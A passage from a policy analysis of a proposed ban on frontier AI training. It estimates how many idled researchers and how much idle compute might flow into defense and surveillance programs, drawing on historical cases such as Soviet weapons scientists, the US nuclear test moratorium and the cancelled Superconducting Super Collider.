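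This effect is easy to exaggerate. Someone who joined a laboratory to prevent a catastrophe may object to autonomous weapons but might be glad to help an intelligence agency detect secret training runs, since the ban depends on such work. Anthropic also grew its staff several times over in 2025 and 2026, and it had a Pentagon contract for part of that time. Many of the new employees presumably cared about safety and did not see the contract as a reason to stay away.

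### How many willing people would be enough

Defense programs do not need to persuade most of the researchers. If a strict ban idled 3,000 to 12,000 people, between 1,500 and 8,700 of them would be US citizens under the earlier assumptions. The table applies three survey results to both ends of that range.

| Assumed share willing | Of 1,500 citizens | Of 8,700 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 38%, the share positive about Pentagon-funded AI work in 2020 | 570 | 3,300 |
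| 42%, the share willing to work on headsets for US soldiers in 2020 | 630 | 3,700 |
| 26%, the share not opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019 | 390 | 2,300 |

The 38% is the most useful of the three figures. It concerns people's own work, and 81% of the CSET survey respondents who gave their citizenship were American, so it comes fairly close to measuring willingness among eligible people. The 26% is weaker evidence because it includes people who had no opinion, and because someone who doesn't oppose a colleague's work on autonomous weapons may still not want to do it.

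American programs could probably use hundreds of frontier researchers in the first year, or perhaps a couple of thousand. Hiring 300 would take one in five of the smaller group of citizens, or about one in 30 of the larger. Hiring 2,000 would take nearly a quarter of the larger group, and more people than the smaller group contains. Willingness would therefore matter a great deal if the ban idled few people or the programs expanded quickly. After a severe ban, the programs might still fill their jobs even if most of the researchers refused.

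The few hundred people most critical to frontier development would have the best civilian offers, and most could probably afford to refuse defense work on principle. Their reluctance would be less of a problem because few defense jobs require anyone who can direct the training of a frontier model, and such training would be illegal under a strict ban anyway. A good engineer who can connect an existing model to an intelligence database would usually be more useful.

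Employees would also lose some of their influence over their employers. Google could not easily replace thousands of engineers in 2018. After a ban, a contractor whose staff objected to a project could hire from a large pool of unemployed researchers. If some of them were willing to do the work, the contractor would have little reason to give in to its staff.

Many researchers could contribute to defense without changing jobs. All eight companies with agreements for classified networks could keep running their existing models for the Pentagon, since a ban would leave inference legal. An engineer who makes Gemini faster for ordinary customers also makes it faster for the military. Someone who would never apply to an arms manufacturer might stay at Google and do this for years.

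### Grants for basic research

The Pentagon can also get around researchers' objections through the basic research it funds at universities. It defines basic research as study aimed at greater knowledge without a specific application in mind. An academic who would refuse to work on a weapon might accept such a grant, and the Pentagon could later use the results in a weapon. If so, surveys of willingness to do weapons work would understate how many researchers would contribute to it after a ban.

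A professor whose research on training methods for general models becomes illegal might apply for a Pentagon grant to study how small image networks can learn from very few examples. Drone programs have very little combat footage to train on, so once she publishes her findings, a contractor could adapt her method to recognize vehicles. Her research would then help a drone program even though she had never worked on a drone and might have refused if the contractor had asked her.

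The CSET survey supports the first step of this argument. A majority of respondents said they would be more willing to accept Pentagon funding if it was for basic research only. In a pilot question answered by only 42 people, respondents were also more positive about grants for basic research than for applied research. Most respondents had a favorable view of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

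Researchers do not always know who is funding their work or what the funding is for. Only 17% of the researchers Aiken and colleagues asked said they always knew the source of a project's funding. A large majority were not at all familiar with the budget categories the Pentagon uses to separate basic research from later stages of development.

Grants also avoid some practical obstacles. Survey respondents often named clearance requirements and limits on publishing as disadvantages of Pentagon work. Basic research is usually unclassified and open to publication, so neither the professor nor her foreign students would need a clearance. It could therefore draw on people who could not be hired by defense programs or would not apply to them.

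Survey respondents who had worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project were more positive about doing so again. Such work may gradually make people more comfortable with the military, but people who already view the military favorably are also more likely to have accepted such a project. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

The second step of the argument is weaker. Once the professor publishes her method, a hospital or a foreign army can use it as easily as an American contractor. The Pentagon's grant diverts her only if she would have studied something else with a civilian grant, such as protein structures instead of small networks for cameras. This would be most likely if civilian research agencies had little money for academics whose old subject had become illegal.

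The ban would also limit what such grants could pay for. The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general models, whoever funds it, so the Pentagon could not fund that work by calling it basic research. It could pay for research on specialized networks, but a program that needs a working system next year would still have to hire engineers willing to build it.

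## Where specialists went after earlier bans and cutbacks

Pentagon grants can draw civilian academics toward military work. In the 1990s, Western governments did the opposite, giving former Soviet weapons scientists grants to do civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite that program as a precedent for helping the AI experts who would lose their jobs under the MIRI draft.

Other specialists have lost their usual work in ways that resemble a ban. American weapons designers had to stop exploding nuclear bombs in 1992. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred German engineers from building many modern weapons. In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The project employed 190 physicists with doctorates, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995).

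### Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its several hundred institutes working on weapons of mass destruction employed an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists and thousands of junior ones, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Many kept their jobs but lost most of their income. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, describes a Carnegie Endowment survey of eight Russian cities that specialized in nuclear weapons or missiles. In the weapons enterprises there, 62% of workers earned less than $50 a month, and more than half of the scientists said they had to take a second job.

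Western governments feared that some of these scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister center in Ukraine followed in 1995.

A team at a weapons institute applied by proposing a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a safer nuclear reactor. Its own government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. If the team wanted American money, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked the project for possible military uses, and outside scientists judged the quality of the research. The officials rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once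 because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended against projects in which fewer than half of the scientists were former senior weapons scientists, because the aim was to employ the people who knew the most.

The centers paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The pay was very attractive locally and cost the donors little.

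In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the estimated original total, worked on American-funded projects at the two centers. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less that year, and GAO found that under the project agreements auditors couldn't track what they did in the remaining months. The centers also had no access to some of the most worrying people, including those at four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense that had never submitted a proposal.

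By 2013 the Moscow center, known as ISTC, had spent over $860 million on projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). Russia withdrew in 2015, and ISTC moved its head office to Kazakhstan.

Few of the scientists appear to have gone to hostile states. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Schweitzer had been the Center's first executive director, so he had a stake in its reputation, and secret sales are hard to count. But it is easy to believe that many experts left for other work, because physicists whose institutes weren't paying them could earn more as traders in Moscow.

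Civilian grants could also help a weapons institute survive. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told GAO that a similar US Energy Department program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek. Some of the money may therefore have preserved the workforce it was supposed to draw away from weapons. A senior Russian atomic energy official later told GAO that the program was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no proliferation risk.

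### A survey on working for hostile states

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to estimate how many might go to a hostile state and whether Western grants made a difference. They asked the scientists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied for one without success, and 38% had never applied.

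| Respondents | Would consider working in one of the four countries |
|---|---|
| All | 21% |
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had not received a Western grant | 25% |

The figures, from Ball's lecture, are slightly inconsistent. With half of the sample in each group, 12% and 25% average 18.5%, not 21%, so at least one of the three probably has a different base. This doesn't matter much for the comparison, because with about 300 people in each group, sampling error of about six points either way can't explain a gap of 13 points.

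It is harder to tell whether the grants caused the gap. Funders did not award them at random, and the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects in Russia or warmer feelings toward the West. The conference paper on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to work in the four countries. This suggests that skill at winning grants does not explain the gap, but scientists who already liked the West may still have been more likely to seek Western grants.

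The sample also left out the Ministry of Atomic Energy's bomb designers, the scientists who worried Western governments most, because the ministry refused access to its institutes. The survey covers other people whose work could relate to weapons. The ISTC program paid for the survey, which evaluated the program's own work.

Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less likely than the others to consider moving to one of the four countries, so a military background doesn't seem to have made people readier to work for any military that would pay. Older scientists were less likely to consider moving. A later article based on the same survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests ahead of social responsibility. If that also holds for AI researchers, who are often young, pay could influence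 them more than their public letters suggest. But Russian scientists in their thirties at the time had watched their profession collapse, which could have made anyone more individualistic.

The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how many idled AI researchers would take defense jobs. An American engineer who joins Anduril can stay in the country and faces no accusation of treason, which should make the move more acceptable than going to North Korea. But she would also have far better civilian offers than a Russian chemist had in 2000. Considering a job is also much easier than taking one. A fifth of 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists would be 6,000 to 15,000 people, far more than are known to have gone.

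### What a similar center could do for AI researchers

The MIRI draft suggests monitoring where former AI researchers work, and Scher and colleagues point to the Center as a way to combine such monitoring with incentives. They want to keep researchers out of illegal AI projects. The Center's aim was similarly narrow. It tried to keep scientists from working for hostile states but did not require them to leave Russia's own weapons institutes. A similar center for AI could achieve its aim without reducing the flow of researchers into American or Chinese defense programs.

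To reduce that flow, the new center would have to pay for full-time civilian work and reject military projects. Otherwise, researchers could spend half the year on protein structures and the other half on drones. Part-time pay would also make the center less effective at preventing illegal research, because someone able to train a model in secret could do it in the unpaid months.

Full-time pay would be expensive. The Center paid about five times the average Russian wage. The average American worker earns around $70,000 a year, so the same multiple would be about $350,000. Paying that to between 3,000 and 12,000 idled people would cost roughly $1 billion to $4.2 billion a year, more than the Center spent on projects in its first two decades. Many of the researchers would find civilian jobs without help, so a government could limit the scheme to the few hundred people most critical to frontier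 development. Paying 300 of them would cost about $100 million a year, but they are also the people $350,000 would tempt least.

### American nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, and President Clinton later extended it. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, together employed more than 20,000 people. Testing had been designers' main way of finding out whether a bomb worked.

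The government still had thousands of nuclear weapons and wanted to be sure they would work as they aged. In 1993 Congress told the Energy Department to find a way to check this without detonating any. The resulting program, Stockpile Stewardship, paid the laboratories to simulate explosions on computers.

The physicists started with measurements from about a thousand past tests. They wrote programs that calculate each stage of an explosion, from the chemical explosives that squeeze the plutonium to the fusion reaction, and adjusted the programs until they reproduced the old measurements. To check individual stages, they ran experiments with powerful lasers and X-rays, or with amounts of plutonium too small to start a chain reaction. The work required some of the world's fastest computers, which the government bought. It also gave the older designers a reason to stay and train physicists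 who had never seen a test.

Staff numbers fell, even though the laboratories still had work to do. By 1995 Livermore's budget was about 12% lower than at the end of the Cold War, according to Physics Today, but it still had about 7,300 employees and $860 million a year. Some of that decline would have happened without the moratorium, because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Across all the national laboratories, including civilian ones, the American Institute of Physics reported that permanent posts for physicists with doctorates were expected to rise slightly, from 3,450 in 1995 to 3,490 in 1996. These figures don't show how many bomb designers left, but they make a mass departure of physicists unlikely. The crews who had drilled the shafts at the Nevada Test Site fared worse, because simulating a nuclear test doesn't require drilling.

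The government was retaining people who already did military work rather than recruiting new ones. They already had security clearances, and Los Alamos is a small town with few other employers of physicists. Most frontier AI researchers have no clearance and live near hundreds of companies that might hire them. A closer parallel would be the government paying AI companies' staff to keep existing models running for the Pentagon, secure them against theft and work out why they fail. This could occupy some of the evaluators and cluster engineers for years, but fewer of the people who invent training methods, whose work the MIRI draft restricts.

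The politics of the nuclear test ban may apply better to general AI. When Clinton announced in 1995 that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear testing, he promised to maintain laboratories that could attract and keep weapons scientists. That promise helped reassure officials and senators who feared the arsenal would decay. The Pentagon could ask for a similar promise in exchange for accepting a ban on general AI, perhaps a long-term budget for specialized military systems. The ban would then increase funding for defense AI, and contractors could offer researchers much more secure jobs than they can with one-year funding.

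### German engineers under the Treaty of Versailles

The 1919 treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. It did not cover rockets, because no army at the time had any that could compete with long-range artillery.

It is unclear how many engineers the Treaty of Versailles put out of work. Some moved to civilian products. Krupp, which had made guns, turned to locomotives, and aircraft designers built airliners and gliders. Others kept working on forbidden weapons abroad. From 1922 the German navy secretly supported a submarine design office in the Netherlands, and the aircraft company Junkers built warplanes near Moscow. These two cases match the usual fear about an AI ban more closely than the rocket program does, because a military employer kept specialists working on the prohibited technology itself.

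Around 1930 the German army's ordnance office began looking for a long-range weapon and assigned an artillery officer, Walter Dornberger, to work on rockets. A club of spaceflight enthusiasts was already launching small liquid-fuel rockets from an old ammunition depot in Berlin. It had little money and relied on donated materials and unemployed craftsmen. After watching a disappointing launch in 1932, the army declined to fund the club but hired one of its members, a 20-year-old student named Wernher von Braun, and paid for his doctoral research. It later recruited several of his friends, as well as engineers from private industry. In 1937 the team moved to a large new center at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where it developed the V-2 missile.

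Wernher von Braun was seven years old when Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, so the treaty did not put him out of work. The Depression probably did more than the treaty to make rocket engineers available, because it left private inventors with few backers besides the army. The treaty may have made rockets more attractive to the army, since officers could develop them without breaking its terms.

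Even that effect is easy to overstate. The army was secretly developing tanks and aircraft despite the treaty, so it might have paid for rockets even if the treaty had banned them. Most of the money came after Hitler openly rejected the military restrictions in March 1935. While the treaty was still in force, the army's rocket team was small enough to fit on one corner of an artillery range. Peenemünde, which employed thousands of people during the war, was built after Germany had stopped observing the treaty.

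Under the MIRI draft, a defense ministry that had planned to use ever better general models might similarly put the money into specialized ones, which would stay legal. But Versailles took away weapons that the German army badly wanted back, while an AI ban would let armed forces keep the models they already have. AI researchers would also have many more potential employers than a rocket enthusiast had in 1932.

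Germany's defeat in 1945 put the Peenemünde engineers out of work. The US Army brought von Braun and more than 100 colleagues to Texas under a secret program called Project Overcast, later Paperclip, while the Soviet Union, Britain and France took others. Scher and colleagues cite Overcast as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. The program kept its recruits away from the Soviet Union by employing them to build missiles for the United States. A government that followed this example after an AI ban would itself be moving AI researchers into defense programs.

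### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider's staff are the most like AI company staff, because most of them were working on a large civilian project when the government stopped it. Congress canceled the accelerator in October 1993, after about $2 billion of spending, because of rising costs, reports of poor management and the federal deficit. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) counts 2,595 employees who were due severance. Each was to get 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued health and life insurance, which would cost the government an average of about $30,000 per employee. According to AIP, the decision was expected to affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide, including those at suppliers and builders.

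The 190 physicists with doctorates left during the next 20 months, the last of them in June 1995. In October 1994, the journal *Science* estimated that about half had found work outside physics, a figure that *Physics Today* repeats. Some were still at the site then, so the final share could have been higher or lower.

The few careers that Physics Today describes vary a lot. Fred Gilman, a senior manager, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, joined a business consulting firm and was soon working at Fidelity Investments. He said it had been hard to get people to understand his skills. George Yost, who had led work on the same detector, had no permanent job in the summer of 1995 and was teaching himself a programming language so he could take contract work.

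Some physicists certainly went to Wall Street after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled. KUNC's *Note to Wall Street* (2011) quotes a letter in which two researchers claimed that many found jobs there, but the letter gives no number. An opinion article in The Harvard Crimson (2013) concedes that a direct link between the cancellation and the rise of financial engineering is hard to prove. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* reports that other physicists hoped to join the Large Hadron Collider, which European governments were planning near Geneva. About two dozen Russian physicists in Texas had even fewer options, because science at home had no money. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* quotes one of them as saying that bread and milk mattered more there.

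There seems to be no published count of how many of the physicists or other staff went into defense. At least 413 of the 2,595 people worked for General Dynamics, Westinghouse or Lockheed, all large military suppliers, so they could have moved to defense work without changing employers. Physicists who moved to weapons laboratories might count as having stayed in physics, so the true number who went into defense could be higher than the stories about Wall Street suggest.

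Defense work was also hard to find in 1993. Livermore was shrinking, and contractors were laying people off as Cold War budgets ended. In 2026, the Pentagon and defense startups are trying to expand. A defense program today would also have more use for someone who can run language models than a 1993 program had for someone who could design a particle detector. More AI researchers would probably move to defense than the Super Collider case suggests.

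The physicists' case may better show how quickly a team breaks up. In 1994 a panel warned that only a few months remained to keep even a small group of knowledgeable staff, according to AIP. No employer hired the physicists as a group, and no new user took over the buildings. A contractor that wanted an intact frontier AI team would have to make an offer before the team's members accepted jobs at different companies.

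### Military background and the first offer

The table compares the people in each case whose next jobs are best known. For Germany, these are the rocket engineers, although the treaty did not displace most of them.

| Group | Size | Already in military work? | Who paid first | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons scientists | 30,000–75,000 senior scientists | Yes | Their institutes, badly and often late; Western governments from 1994 | Many stayed at their institutes; tens of thousands left for trade and odd jobs |
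| US weapons laboratories | More than 20,000 staff, most of whom kept their jobs | Yes | US government | Simulation at the same laboratories |
| German rocket engineers | A handful in 1932, thousands by the war | Mostly no | German army | Army missiles |
| Super Collider staff | 2,595, including 190 physicists with doctorates | Mostly no | US government, as severance; then ordinary employers | About half of the physicists left physics; nobody seems to have counted the rest |

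The source of funding is a better guide than military experience to where specialists went. Where a military employer was ready to pay, as in Germany and at the American laboratories, people worked for it. Von Braun had joined a club because he wanted to travel into space, but he spent his career building weapons until the 1950s. Soviet bomb and missile specialists, despite their military experience, ended up selling goods in Moscow.

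This is partly true by definition, since anyone an army pays is working for the army. It is more useful to compare the alternatives people had. Von Braun's club could not pay him a salary. Physicists in Texas could apply to universities, banks and software companies, and many took jobs there though they would have preferred physics. In the early 1990s, a Russian physicist had few attractive job options at home, so a modest foreign grant could make a large difference.

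Idled AI researchers would be most like the Texas physicists, because they would have civilian offers and no previous tie to the military. But defense programs would also be competing for them, as they hardly were for the physicists in 1993. Most would therefore probably take civilian jobs, and a larger minority than in Texas would probably go into defense. These cases don't show how large that minority would be. The records of technology workers who changed industries are a better starting point for an estimate, though they have faults too.

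The Super Collider and the Soviet institutes show that idled specialists don't always end up in weapons programs, and von Braun's career shows that civilians sometimes do. These four cases can't show how often either happens, because people remember them for their outcomes. German engineers who went on to design locomotives, for instance, get less attention. A different choice of cases could also have tilted the comparison. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, for example, the government turned part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research center. Adding that case would make it seem more common for governments to move weapons scientists into civilian work.

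Each case also has an obvious cause besides the ban or cutback. The Soviet economy had collapsed, the Cold War had ended, and Germany was in a depression and then rearming. With only four cases and at least as many other causes, there is no way to separate the effects of the bans and cutbacks from those of the other causes.

A government can influence which job offers reach researchers first. The Center began funding projects more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by then many scientists had found other ways to earn a living. After an AI ban, civilian companies could make offers long before most researchers could get a security clearance, though defense programs could hire some of them for unclassified work in the meantime. A government that wanted to keep researchers in civilian science would need a fund ready to pay them on the day the ban took effect, and it could set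 one up while the treaty was still being negotiated.

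## How much compute specialized military systems can use

A defense program can take on a laid-off researcher by filling one vacancy, but it needs a large computing task to use a data center with 100,000 idle chips. The MIRI draft might idle 3.1 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents at five American laboratories. Defense programs might not use many of them, partly because specialized systems are small. Training a network to recognize tanks takes a tiny fraction of the computation that went into GPT-4, so even a well-funded program might leave most of the chips unused.

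This is largely right about training but much less certain for inference, because a network that took an hour to train may then run day and night on video from millions of cameras.

### Filling a cluster with training runs

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so each chip does about 10^15 FLOP per second. They assume the chips run 8-bit calculations at half their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

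At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours. Keeping the cluster busy for a year would take about 3,150 runs at the cap, or nearly nine a day, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one in writing. Defense programs would need roughly 100,000 such runs a year to occupy all the chips that the draft might idle.

Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the draft does not limit how many a country may do. Suppose a military has 1,000 recognition networks for different cameras, terrains and targets, and retrains all of them every week to keep up with new camouflage. Even if every run used the full 10^22 FLOP, which is much more than most recognition networks need, the cluster would be busy for 60 days a year.

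### What real specialized models needed

The last step in building a specialized system, adapting an existing model to its task, can take little compute. *Standing on Open Shoulders*, a 2026 paper, describes adapting open image-recognition models to identify British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras, which is technically similar to adapting one to identify vehicles. A training run took about 44 minutes on a single graphics card, which would be less than 3 × 10^18 FLOP even if the card had been as fast as an H100.

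Training the original models took most of the compute, but even that amount can be modest. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports that one general-purpose image network took 180 hours to train on 32 A100s, the chip that Nvidia sold before the H100. At half of the A100's maximum 16-bit speed, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral puts the training of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at an estimated 50,000 A100-hours, or about $80,000. At the same assumed speed, that is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

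The largest biology models come closer to the cap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), it was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule, which *C3P* (2026) applies to several genome models, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. For Evo 2 this gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI cap. A successor of that size would need an exemption, even though it would clearly not be a chatbot.

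The table compares these models with Grok 4, a general model that Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife recognition, adapted from an open model | Under 3 × 10^18 | A fraction of a second |
| Image network | 3 × 10^21 | Half a minute |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^22 | 5 minutes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 1.7 hours |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6 hours |
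| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 58 days |

It would not be practical to spread one wildlife model over 100,000 chips. The cluster would train many small models at the same time, but the total computation would be the same.

Such a cluster could train a whole scientific field's AI models in less than a year. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models, almost all released since September 2024. Compute estimates exist for only a few, and they range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Even if every model had been trained from scratch with 10^24 FLOP, the cluster could have trained them all in about 140 days, and the developers of about one in five actually started from an existing model.

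These comparisons leave out experiments, which can use far more compute than the final run. The whole project behind the image network took 3.75 million A100-hours, about 650 times as much as the run in the table, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed. If defense programs paid for 1,000 such projects a year, they would occupy about 67,000 H100s, or 2% of what the MIRI draft might idle. At the hourly price implied by couteiral's estimate, each project would cost about $6 million in compute, 35 times the PLA's average AI contract with a private company.

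The treaty might not allow such a project anyway. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many versions of a network with different settings to find the best. Inspectors could therefore treat some of the experiments as one run, which might exceed the cap even if each version was small.

Specialized models can also use chips inefficiently. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold* reports that each training step of AlphaFold 3 takes about ten times as long as a step of a language model of similar size. A cluster training only models this slow would be fully used by about 315 runs at the cap instead of 3,150. But MegaFold is a set of fixes for this problem, and some of the researchers idled by a ban would be good at finding more.

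Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading specialized protein models, such as AlphaFold, has recently grown by a factor of 2.2 a year (uncertainty range 1.1 to 7.4). At that rate, a model that needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP would have a successor at the MIRI cap in four to five years. Military networks might grow as fast if idled researchers joined defense programs, but most of the idled chips would be old by the time those networks reached the cap.

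### Watching cameras

Running a trained network takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. A token is a small piece of text or of an image, and the active parameters are the ones the network uses for that token. Training takes about three times as much compute per token because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

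Suppose a government has 100 million cameras and examines one frame from each every ten seconds, or 10 million frames a second. If each frame becomes 1,000 tokens, the network has to process 10 billion tokens a second. A network with 10 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the system needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At the earlier rate of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the government would need about 200,000 H100s running all the time.

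Published figures exist for one input, the number of cameras, but they vary enormously. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) cites a 2017 article that put China's Skynet surveillance system at 20 million cameras. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* cites the research firm IHS Markit's estimate of 700 million cameras in China and about a billion worldwide. KION, a Californian news station, reports an upper estimate of 600 million for China from a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Some of the gap is growth since 2017, and some probably comes from counting different things, such as police cameras in one case and every shop camera in the other.

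| Change to the example | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None (100 million cameras) | 200,000 |
| 20 million cameras | 40,000 |
| 600 million cameras | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion cameras | 2 million |
| One frame a second instead of one every ten seconds | 2 million |
| 1 billion active parameters instead of 10 billion | 20,000 |
| A simple filter in the camera discards 99% of frames | 2,000 |
| 600 million cameras and one frame a second | 12 million |

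The compute in the last row is more than three times what the MIRI draft might idle, and about equal to the lower estimate for all AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The filter changes the result by as much, but downward. Most cameras show an empty corridor or a parked car for most of the day, and a sensible engineer would not pay to have a large model process the same scene 8,640 times.

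Actual use may be near the lower end. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, local authorities are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, so that software can analyze behavior and officials can search video by typing a description. With the other inputs unchanged, 5 million cameras would need 10,000 H100s.

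The chip counts could also be too low, because they include only the time spent on arithmetic. A chip may also have to wait for data from its memory, and a model may need more memory than one chip has. For instance, the smaller version of Evo 2 needs at least eight H100s to process a sequence of a million DNA letters, though a single H100 could do the arithmetic in about 14 seconds at the rate used here. If surveillance software ran at a quarter of that rate, the original example would need 800,000 chips.

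Monitoring text takes much less compute than monitoring video. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. If a billion people each wrote or spoke 20,000 tokens a day, and other software converted the speech to text, a model with 10 billion active parameters could process all of it on about 4,600 H100s. A state that only wanted to monitor its citizens' messages would therefore have little use for a large idle data center.

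Camera analysis would still work if inspectors slowed the connections between chips to prevent training, because each server can analyze a frame without data from the others. A police district could even analyze its footage without a declared site. In the original example one H100 serves 500 cameras, so the 16 H100s allowed to go unmonitored would serve 8,000, provided the district did not network them with other clusters. Aguirre's proposed speed cap would restrict a national camera network only if regulators counted all its servers as one system.

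However, the idle chips and the cameras are mostly in different countries. All five laboratories are American, and at least 60% of the world's cameras may be in China. American armed forces and intelligence agencies have video from drones, satellites and bases, but probably far fewer than 100 million live feeds. If they watched 100,000 feeds at one frame a second with a model ten times larger, they would need 20,000 H100s.

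The MIRI draft would make it easier to sell idle AI chips to those who operate the cameras. It gives sales of AI chips between member countries a presumption of approval, so a company with an idle data center could ask to sell its chips to a Chinese buyer. American export controls might still prevent the sale, and Congress would surely object if the buyer was a police ministry. But if China joined the treaty, the United States would lose one of its main reasons for withholding the chips, the fear that Chinese laboratories would use them to train frontier models.

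### Drones and cyber operations

Weapons need very little inference from data centers. A drone that runs a network with 100 million parameters on 30 frames a second, again with 1,000 tokens per frame, needs 6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of what an H100 can do. If all of the roughly 340,000 small drones that the Pentagon plans to buy flew at once, together they would need about as much compute as 2,000 H100s provide.

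Idle H100s could not supply even that, because the chip has to be on the drone. One H100 also costs about ten times the whole budget for one of these drones. The MIRI draft could make suitable chips harder to get, since it restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and its definition of an AI chip includes chips that only run models.

Data centers can still analyze drone video after a flight. If each of the 340,000 drones recorded 20 minutes of video a day, about 100 H100s could run a network with 10 billion active parameters on one frame from every second of it.

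Cyber operations can use far more compute because they rely on large general models that an agency could keep running after a ban. Suppose an agency runs a million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each working on its own target and generating 100 tokens a second. At the earlier rate, this takes 20,000 H100s. The real number might be closer to 200,000, since generating text is less efficient than reading it because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token. A million copies is also a lot for an agency that may have only a few thousand people to direct them.

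Searching software for flaws could use even more compute. The same model, running on 100,000 H100s, would take a little over three minutes to read ten billion lines of code at about ten tokens per line. Checking each line a thousand times, for a different kind of mistake each time, would take more than two days. An agency could keep adding passes for as long as it had chips, though each pass would probably find fewer flaws than the one before.

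### Whether cheap chips would create their own uses

These examples are mostly based on how defense programs use computing now. But if a ban left millions of chips idle, the price of renting them would fall, and programs could afford uses they now consider wasteful. A police force might examine every frame of video instead of one in a hundred. A drone program might train a thousand versions of its software and keep the best.

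Simulated combat is the best candidate for a large new use of compute, because it could relieve the shortage of combat footage. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no records of human games. A drone program could likewise run a million simulated battles at once, each with 100 drones making ten decisions a second. If a network with 100 million parameters processes 100 tokens for each decision, running the drones' networks would require 20,000 H100s, and learning from the results would bring the total to 60,000. Simulating the flight, weather and radar would require additional compute.

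The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play, so this program's computation would count toward the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The program would reach the cap in under five hours, when the drones would already have fought for more than 500 years of simulated time. It would then have to stop, and either start again with a new network or get an exemption.

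Training for a thousand simulated years might not be much better than training for 500 if the simulator is wrong. A network trained in a simulator that treats leaves as transparent will learn to fly through trees, and more training there will only reinforce the error. To correct the simulator, engineers need recordings of real jamming, weather and crashes from sensors and test flights. The American nuclear weapons laboratories could check their simulations against about a thousand past tests, but few armed forces have comparable records of fights between autonomous drones.

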